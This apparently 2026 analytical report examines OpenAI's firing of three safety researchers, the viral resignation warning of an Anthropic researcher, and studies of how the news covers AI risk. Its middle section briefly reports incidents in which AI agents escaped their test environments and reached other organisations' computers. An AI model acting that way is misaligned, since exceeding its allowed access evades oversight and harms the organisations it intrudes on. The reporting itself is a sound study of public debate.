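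In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever having fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the letter that the industry must keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. As in 2024, OpenAI endorsed its critics' general aims but did not discuss the specific complaint. This time it had a better excuse, since employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of OpenAI's account, conceded this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

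A longer Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave some of the background. In September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked to see the researchers' private messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to Balesni, they suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information. Some of the three researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, but using it was not the sole reason for the firings. Greenblatt denied being the source, and all three researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company.

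Both sides agree that the researchers had talked to outside safety organisations, which was part of the job for at least one of them. Nobody has publicly established what sensitive information they mishandled, if any, or whether it had anything to do with the leak. Wang's case became more puzzling when OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the email account itself. The researchers' claim that OpenAI used these matters as a pretext is also unproven. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had spent months raising concerns about monitoring, and added, "I believe that was why I was fired." He was in a good position to suspect this, but he was inferring a motive from the timing and the lack of a better explanation.

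The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

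## The September 2026 resignation from Anthropic and why it spread

Jacob Coxon was a junior figure compared with Jan Leike or Ilya Sutskever. He was a mathematician who had studied at Cambridge, and he joined OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Meet Jacob Coxon*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that he switched to safety research a week before he resigned, but that this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". On the evening of 8 September he posted seven messages on X from a park bench in San Francisco.

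According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, Coxon wrote the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend, asked about ten people to share it and hoped it would go slightly viral. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he also gave the Wall Street Journal the story before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, shared the thread with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. When PBS News Hour covered the resignation the next evening, the main post had more than 70 million views. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

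People still working at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70 percent unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown reduced it.

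Coxon then gave several interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could not outsmart people to that degree. He also said he feared recursive self-improvement. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. International Business Times reported both remarks in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

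Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a briefing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that no earlier warning from the leading companies had produced such a quick response from both American parties. But Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already said the week before that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. A Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

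### Earlier warnings and their audiences

Researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before, which allows a natural comparison between several similar cases with very different results. Lichtenberg collected the figures for X.

| Who left | What they warned of | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | AGI might arrive much sooner than he had thought | No figure, because he spoke to The New York Times |
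| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it "could kill us all" by 2030 | More than 100 million within days |

These numbers are rough. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so one person can add several. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) treated views as people when it said the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The counts also cover different lengths of time, and X may have changed how it chooses posts for people's feeds between 2024 and 2026. Hinton can't be ranked, but he was far better known than Coxon, and his departure made news around the world. Still, Coxon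 got about 28 times as many views as Leike, and differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Leike complained about the priorities of one company, while Coxon said that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. Lichtenberg called their posts "nearly identical", but any explanation of the gap has to allow for that difference.

### Five explanations

When WIRED asked Coxon why his warning had gained wide attention, he said it was "basically a question of timing". He pointed to the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agreed that the Hugging Face attack had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own in the week Coxon resigned. Coxon's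 explanation is consistent with the dates of Leike's and Sharma's posts, which both came before that summer.

But other warnings came after the first incidents and had much less effect. Lichtenberg counted July's staff petition for pacing AI development, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed, among the episodes that had produced no comparable political response. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Pachocki had also published his worries about self-improving AI two days before Coxon's thread. The incidents probably made people more willing to believe Coxon, but they were not enough by themselves to make a warning spread.

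Hubinger's reply may explain why the warning spread. Axios judged that it made the warning "vastly more explosive". People can dismiss a man who has just quit as disgruntled, and Anthropic could have said that his views were unusual. Both became much harder once the head of its alignment science team had written "Jacob is correct here". Leike received no comparable support in 2024, when Altman agreed only that OpenAI had more to do.

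Hubinger may have replied because the thread was already spreading, in which case his reply was partly a result of the attention he is supposed to have caused. If X published minute-by-minute view counts, researchers could see whether growth sped up after he posted. Insiders had also voiced agreement before, when the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. The new element in September was employees publicly siding with someone accusing their own employer.

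Lichtenberg gave most weight to the backlash against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. By the time Coxon posted, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Many people also feared for their jobs.

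Before Coxon resigned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that everyday worries about jobs and cyberattacks might get extinction onto the political agenda, although someone who objects to a higher electricity bill may not care about superintelligence. Campaigners were also trying to build public interest before the resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety.

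The backlash explains why politicians responded better than it explains the number of views. A senator whose voters are angry about data centres has a good reason to take up any warning about AI. But Lichtenberg's sources date the turn in American opinion to February and March 2026, which is when Sharma resigned, and his post got only about a million views. If opinion soured over several months, audiences should have grown over several months too, so the backlash doesn't obviously explain a jump to more than 100 million views.

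The wording may also have helped the thread spread. Sharma said "the world is in peril" without naming a culprit or a date, and "shiny products" is a phrase about management. Coxon named the danger, gave a deadline and attributed the belief to the people building the technology. He also added "this is not a marketing stunt", which answered the obvious objection before anyone could raise it. But blunt language had not had this effect before. Altman had talked of "lights out for all of us" in 2023, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute devoted to the danger, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Perhaps the wording was effective only because the speaker had just quit a leading company. The wording explanation would be the easiest to test, because researchers could show people different versions of the thread in a survey experiment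 and ask whether they would share it.

The last possibility is that a few early shares set off the rest, either by luck or, as some of Coxon's critics believe, by design. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky, had sent an email trying to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. That day Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treated the email as proof that this was false. Coxon made a narrower claim to The Washington Post, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, according to a passage quoted by Althouse (2026) in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*.

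If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading. But the email dates from the day after the post, which already had tens of millions of views by then, so it explains his television appearances better than the original spread. RedState also reported that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with the resignation. That would be stronger evidence of planning, but it still wouldn't show why people shared the thread.

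Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made the broadest version of the charge, arguing that Coxon had feared AGI before he joined either company and that a network of like-minded people helped him choose the timing. Many in that network belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Goertzel also thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt, which is compatible with planning publicity. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* pointed out that Pirate Wires had not challenged what Coxon said about the risk. The theory is weak because the same network existed when Leike resigned. Leike was much better known in it than Coxon, and his post got 6.1 million views.

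### Availability cascades

A small push can have very large effects if each person who repeats a claim makes the next person likelier to repeat it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call one such process an availability cascade, and Lichtenberg applied the idea to Coxon's thread. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone states a belief in public, for instance that AI could soon kill everyone.
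2. Other people repeat it. Some are persuaded, some assume that those who spoke earlier must know something, and some would rather not look careless about a danger that their friends take seriously.
3. The repetition makes the danger easy to call to mind. People tend to judge an event likelier when they can easily think of it, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic.
4. The belief now seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. Reporters cover the reaction, politicians comment on the coverage, and the process returns to the second step with a larger audience.

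These steps don't depend on whether the belief is true, because true and false warnings can both be vivid and easy to repeat.

The information cascade, a model from economics, shows how little evidence a large crowd can represent. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each reader's private judgment of it is right two times in three. The first reader judges it sound and shares it, which makes the odds that it is sound 2 to 1. If a second reader does the same, the odds rise to 4 to 1. The third reader privately judges it unsound, which halves the odds, but they still favour the warning by 2 to 1, so the third reader sensibly shares it anyway. The fourth reader is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. Even if a million people share the warning, the odds are still only 4 to 1, because only the first two readers' decisions revealed their private judgments.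 In this model, one in five unsound warnings eventually spreads this way.

It is hard to observe how much luck matters, because history happens only once. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these people into eight separate groups. The same songs became hits in some groups and not in others. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that people liked best when they couldn't see the download numbers seldom did badly.

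The 170 million views of Coxon's thread are very little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Lichtenberg likewise pointed out that the size of the audience does not make Coxon more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence, because he knows Anthropic's research first-hand and was not simply repeating a popular view. But he, Marks and Coxon worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had reached the conclusion independently.

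### Why one case cannot separate the causes

All five proposed causes were present in September 2026: recent incidents, colleagues who agreed, an angry public, a frightening sentence and well-connected people to share it. Their effects are hard to separate because there are 32 possible combinations of the causes and only a handful of warnings to compare. Nobody can know what would have happened to the same thread if Hubinger had said nothing.

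The causes may also have strengthened one another, in which case it makes little sense to divide the spread among them. If the incidents multiplied the audience by five and the agreement of colleagues such as Hubinger multiplied it by five again, the audience would be 25 times as large, which is close to the gap between Leike and Coxon. Removing either cause would cut the audience by 80 percent, so it would be true of each that most of the spread depended on it.

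Later resignations don't help much to explain why Coxon's spread, because his changed the conditions for those that followed. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October, the incidents were still recent and the public was still angry, but readers had already heard an insider say something similar.

### Criticism of the coverage

The most common complaint was that Coxon had produced no evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and wanted specific examples of negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. Forlini, who quoted them both, complained that there were no screenshots, emails, names of bad managers or projects that a regulator could shut down.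 In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) made a similar complaint about AI warnings in general in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*.

This is partly a criticism of reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, which leads readers to expect a revelation, but Coxon acknowledged that he was not disclosing any secrets.

Whether Coxon needed documents depends on the claim. He reported that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone. Testimony is the normal evidence for what people believe, and several colleagues gave it under their own names. An anonymous survey of staff would be better evidence, since those who disagreed had less reason to post, and Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes. He also wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Krietzberg's objection is fair for this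 claim, which is an accusation about conduct, especially since Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Forlini's criticism that he suggested no remedy is less fair. Coxon wrote in his thread that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though he did not say who should impose it or how.

His defenders also pointed out that he left without any Anthropic shares. Employees have to stay for six months before they own any, and Coxon left after four, not long before the company was expected to sell shares to the public. Forlini thought this showed that he meant what he said, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the future. Leaving when he did makes it implausible that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value for his own benefit. Axios reported that he still held shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI as well.

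Other critics thought reporters deferred too readily to anyone from the industry. In Prospect, Philip Ball found "remarkably" little questioning of what Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were based on. He described the 9 September edition of the BBC's *Newsnight*, in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how anyone arrives at such a figure. Ball also quoted Emily Bender, who wants many kinds of expertise in the debate. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

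Delangue had a point, since training a model does not make anyone an expert on human survival. But it does teach people what the models can do and how well their makers understand them, which outsiders often can't find out. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it would also disqualify insiders who report misconduct. Axios took nearly the opposite position. Its editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless not to take them seriously, because the people giving them had seen models that the public had not. A reporter who accepts that reasoning has even more reason to ask those people what they saw.

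In the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some of the coverage did include useful context. Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which itself moved Hubinger's deadline several years earlier, reported two forecasts with much later dates. Nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A larger group of experts and people with good prediction records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent.

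The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks the spread between such numbers shows that nobody knows. She suspects the lower figure is closer to the truth, but mainly advises treating all of them as guesses. A viewer who saw only Hinton and Derbyshire would have learned that a Nobel laureate found "more than 10 percent" reasonable, but not that other people who had studied the question gave a figure many times smaller.

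## What news coverage of AI contains when it is counted

Examples such as the *Newsnight* interview show that some coverage of AI is alarming and uncritical, but they do not show how common such coverage is. Content analysis can measure this for the outlets and dates that researchers choose. The counts up to mid-2026 have broadly similar results. Most AI news was about business and present-day uses of the technology, somewhat more of it was favourable than unfavourable, and a small share of stories mentioned extinction.

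### Two opposite complaints

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argued that reporters tend to follow the technology industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. Many people in the industry think nearly the reverse, that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen was then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. He relied partly on a study of British news from 2018, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team found few critical voices in their country's established media. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, most of which reported a sharp rise in AI news and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

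Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long studied technology coverage, wrote in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that doomsday scenarios flooded the media in the months after ChatGPT's release. She cited a June 2023 TIME cover that read "The End of Humanity". She thinks editors favour such stories because people read them. A Guardian writer said his article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases, and an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Ryan Heath, one of the journalists she interviewed, gave a different reason for negative coverage, which is that congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone to account.

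Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters quote these warnings without explaining where they come from. Many come from effective altruism and the rationality movement, an overlapping community that grew up around online forums about better reasoning. She wants reporters to say who funds the organisations that give the warnings. She offers examples, but does not test her complaint by counting how many stories that quote such an organisation mention its funders. She also opposes the people she studies, and accuses them of trying to stop optimists from building AI.

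Nielsen accepts that sensational stories about killer robots exist, so he and Weiss-Blatt disagree mainly about how typical they are.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal that had AI as a central topic. They were published between July 2021 and June 2022, a quiet period between a peak of coverage in 2019 and the surge that followed ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded each article by hand for 40 features, including whether it gave more prominence to AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

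Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. This lead depends heavily on The Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper that supplied 100 of the articles and in which benefits led by 58 percent to 27. Costs led by 50 percent to 29 in The Washington Post and by 43 to 38 in The New York Times, so "mostly positive" describes the Journal's coverage much better than that of the other two. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40.

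The most common criticism was that AI didn't work well enough. More than half the articles mentioned its shortcomings, while only five mentioned mass job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used them usually criticised them as hype. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the coverage expressed mild disappointment in AI at the time, which fits neither complaint well.

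Their results on sources do support Nielsen. Of the 52 articles in which reporters quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, such as its developers or sellers, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits. The share was 46 percent when reporters also quoted other people, and 12 percent when they quoted nobody with a stake. The choice of sources may not have caused all of this difference, because an article's subject can determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter will naturally call the maker for a story about a product launch, and a civil-rights group for one about police surveillance. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 articles, 56 percent of which mainly stressed costs.

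### How often extinction comes up

The largest of the academic counts is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They were able to retrieve 42,853 English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 168 news sites in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort them into categories. This left 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one article could report several kinds.

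| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, appearing in about 1,180 articles. That is under 3 percent of all the articles the researchers retrieved, many of which reported no harm.

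The ranking covers only six of Allaham and colleagues' 12 broad categories, because GPT-4o was too unreliable on the others. Some of the omitted categories may have received more coverage than existential risk. The existential category is also broader than extinction, since it includes loss of control leading to war and AI systems that act against human interests. An article counted if it mentioned such a risk anywhere, even in one sentence. The count therefore doesn't measure how many stories were mainly about extinction, though that number must be smaller than 1,180 if the model sorted the articles correctly.

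Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

The same team's study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, has more detail on politics but less on extinction. Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 with these categories, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study. But the catalogue puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions, so the totals don't show how often extinction came up. That category appeared in about a fifth of the American articles.

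The US comparison covered 7,893 articles from 69 news sites and used an independent website's ratings of each site's politics. Misuse of AI by malicious people appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles on the right and 25 percent on the left. Economic and environmental harms appeared more often on the left, in 37 percent of articles compared with 26 percent on the right.

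Within these categories, left- and right-leaning outlets reported very different fears. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets reported that the government might make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets feared that people would use it to spread far-right conspiracy theories. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. Under safety and failures, the left-leaning examples were about chatbots with weak safeguards, and the right-leaning ones were about human extinction and loss of control. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the difference and did not count them, but they are consistent with the 27-country study, which found a higher share of existential risk on the right.

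Databases of AI accidents also rely on news reports, including the AI Incidents Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. Their totals therefore depend partly on press attention, and a rise could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more reporters are looking for such harm, or both.

### Who has standing

Measurements of who has standing in AI news depend on what counts as speaking. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) measured standing in two ways on the same material. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland) and ran from November 2020 to 17 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Eleven trained coders read 2,594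 articles, kept the 1,588 that contained some interpretation of AI, and recorded who offered each interpretation. Software then identified the people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences.

| Type of speaker | Share according to human coders | Share according to software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

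The software missed most of the journalists because reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. It overcounted politicians because it counted people who were the subject of a sentence even when they said nothing, as in "The minister arrived in Berlin." The human coders' figures are therefore the better measure of standing. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, which examined New York Times articles from early 2024, distinguishes the people a newspaper mentions from those it quotes.

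In the human count, reporters supplied most of the interpretations. Business supplied about 36 percent of the rest and scientists about 31 percent. Business had a much smaller lead than in the 2018 British study, and Zai and colleagues rejected their prediction that it would dominate.

But some of the scientists also work for companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined how often news outlets in Britain and the United States mentioned the most-cited academic experts on AI. Those with an industry affiliation made up 16 percent of the group and received 18.3 percent of its academic citations but 64.8 percent of its news mentions. In each country, ten people accounted for more than 70 percent of all mentions. A story that quotes a chief executive and a professor may therefore seem to include an independent voice when both have ties to the industry.

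The two methods also disagreed about tone, although both found that progress, meaning AI's practical usefulness or the concrete damage it might do, was the most common frame and ethics the least common. The human coders judged most of the progress interpretations favourable, but the software found more unfavourable ones. For economic consequences, too, the software's balance of favourable and unfavourable interpretations was the opposite of the coders'. Zai and colleagues attribute these differences to the software's poor handling of context. A story about a program that finds tumours early, for example, may be full of words such as "cancer" and "death" and still be good news. Anyone who says that AI coverage is mostly negative should therefore say whether people or software judged the tone.

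The "boon and bane" frame covered predictions of both extinction and paradise. Among the people who used it, politicians and business people were the most euphoric, while campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science were more often apocalyptic. Lab leaders who warn about their own products fit this division poorly, but such warnings had hardly begun to appear in these newspapers.

### Carma's figures on companies and their leaders

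CARMA, which sells media monitoring to companies, has counted more recent coverage. According to CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?*, the firm's report for 2025 covered 12,000 articles from 500 large outlets in 37 markets and was written for communications managers. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives the main results. The firm's next report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covered 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026.

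| Measure | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of coverage of AI companies | 22% | 21% |
| Anthropic's share | 4% | 17% |
| Sam Altman's share of coverage of AI leaders | 33% | 28% |
| Elon Musk's share | 27% | 30% |
| Dario Amodei's share | 4% | 17% |
| Articles with a positive tone | 57% | 47% |
| Articles with a negative tone | 13% | 28% |

The second report covered 45 markets instead of 37, so some of the change may come from the different sample, but the rise of Anthropic and Amodei is probably too large to be explained that way. Carma attributed their rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls.

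Carma's interpretation of Anthropic's publicity changed with the numbers. Carma said in its account of 2025 that Anthropic's "good guy" strategy was not working, then said in its 2026 report that it had "finally paid off". Carma advises its customers that consistent behaviour builds a reputation, and it presents Anthropic as proof. But a company that quarrels with the Pentagon will get into the news whether or not it has spent years talking about safety. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much of the new coverage approved of Anthropic's position and how much only reported the quarrel.

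The figures on chief executives also need care. Carma reported that they made up 43 percent of the leading commentators on AI in 2025, but according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, they featured in only a little more than one article in ten. Both can be true, because the 43 percent leaves out articles without any such commentator. For early 2026, the summary of Sanchis's report puts chief executives at almost half of commentators, but its chart gives them 30 percent, with another 25 percent for other senior executives. Journalists make up just 2 percent in that chart, against 62.6 percent in the human coding by Zai and colleagues, so the two counts must rest on very different definitions of a commentator.

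Carma's reports suggest that AI news was becoming more negative shortly before the surge of September 2026, though two-thirds of the mentions that Carma classed as opportunities or risks were still about opportunities. Existential threat was one of the recurring storylines Carma tracked, but the top four were productivity, the need for regulation, AI as a trusted partner and an international arms race. The leading risk in the 2025 coverage was AI operating beyond human oversight, the loss of control that Jacob Coxon would later warn about. In early 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it.

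### How both complaints can be right

Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt are partly talking about different samples. Nielsen's evidence covers the whole output of news organisations, including routine reports on products and investments that few people remember. Weiss-Blatt's covers magazine covers, headlines and the most-read articles. If 3 percent of AI stories were about extinction and each had five times as many readers as any other AI story, they would make up about 13 percent of the AI stories that people read. The factor of five is only an illustration from the Guardian writer's comparison of two articles, and a proper estimate would need readership figures for thousands.

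Most of the studies behind Nielsen's view also predate ChatGPT, whereas Weiss-Blatt's main examples are from the first half of 2023. She later wrote that the mood had shifted from seeing AI as a threat towards seeing it as an opportunity. Hope and fear can also grow together over long periods. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a 2026 paper on how people make sense of AI, reports that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of New York Times coverage and documented both growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits such as better health care.

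A single story can also justify both complaints. If a reporter quotes Amodei on the danger of catastrophe and nobody else, the story follows industry's lead and spreads alarm. Researchers would code its tone as negative and its sources as dominated by business. Bode combined the complaints in September 2026, when he wrote that the technology industry had convinced the press to "hyperventilate" about doomsday. The older finding that coverage relying on industry sources tends to be favourable may therefore hold less well for stories about lab leaders' warnings.

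João Magalhães and Rik Smit think "hype" is the wrong word for much of this coverage. They studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Reporters at all three often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as rivals struggling over the outcome, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons. Magalhães and Smit call this "mediated technological drama", in which journalists take part in the story as well as report it.

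The idea of a drama, like Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, explains why both frightening and enthusiastic stories can make AI seem certain to arrive. Magalhães argues that newspapers served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who reject the way companies are introducing it. His criticism is harder to test than a claim about tone, because the person classifying an article has to notice an option it leaves out. The university's summary describes recurring themes but gives no percentages, so readers can't tell from it whether drama was more common than plain business reporting.

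### The gap after June 2026

Most of these samples end long before Coxon's resignation. The most recent academic sample ends in October 2024 and Carma's ends in June 2026, so none of them can show how much coverage changed during what Axios called the "online panic" after his posts.

Critics have revived the complaint about panic, using examples from television. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, wrote on 15 September that AI was the top story on all three networks' evening news. In his view, ABC and NBC echoed hysterical fears, while CBS let viewers decide for themselves. He wrote for NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias in the media. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, made a similar complaint on Fox News' website three days later and likened the coverage to past panic about global warming.

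Other broadcasters ridiculed the warnings. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collected remarks by Sean Hannity, Laura Ingraham, Ben Shapiro and others, many from 14 September, the day President Trump called the push for caution a "hoax". The National Memo is as partisan as NewsBusters, and both chose clips that suited their argument. The two collections show that the tone varied widely between channels, but not which tone was more common.

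Researchers who count the autumn's coverage will need to distinguish stories that mention the claim that AI could cause extinction from stories that endorse it. Otherwise, a mocking segment on Fox and an anxious one on ABC would be counted together under existential risk. It would help to follow Vicsek and colleagues, whose coders did not record a harm if the article said it was unlikely. Researchers will also have to decide how to treat reprints. If 50 outlets run the same Associated Press report, it is better to count it once when studying how reporters work and 50 times when studying what the public saw.

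Studies of AI news should also report both the number of stories that mention extinction and their share of all AI stories, because the two can grow at very different rates. If outlets published 1,000 AI stories a week in the spring and 3 percent mentioned extinction, that would be 30 stories a week. If they published 5,000 a week in September and 6 percent mentioned it, that would be 300. The number would have risen tenfold while the share only doubled, and most AI stories still would not have mentioned extinction.

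## What headlines do to a claim about AI risk

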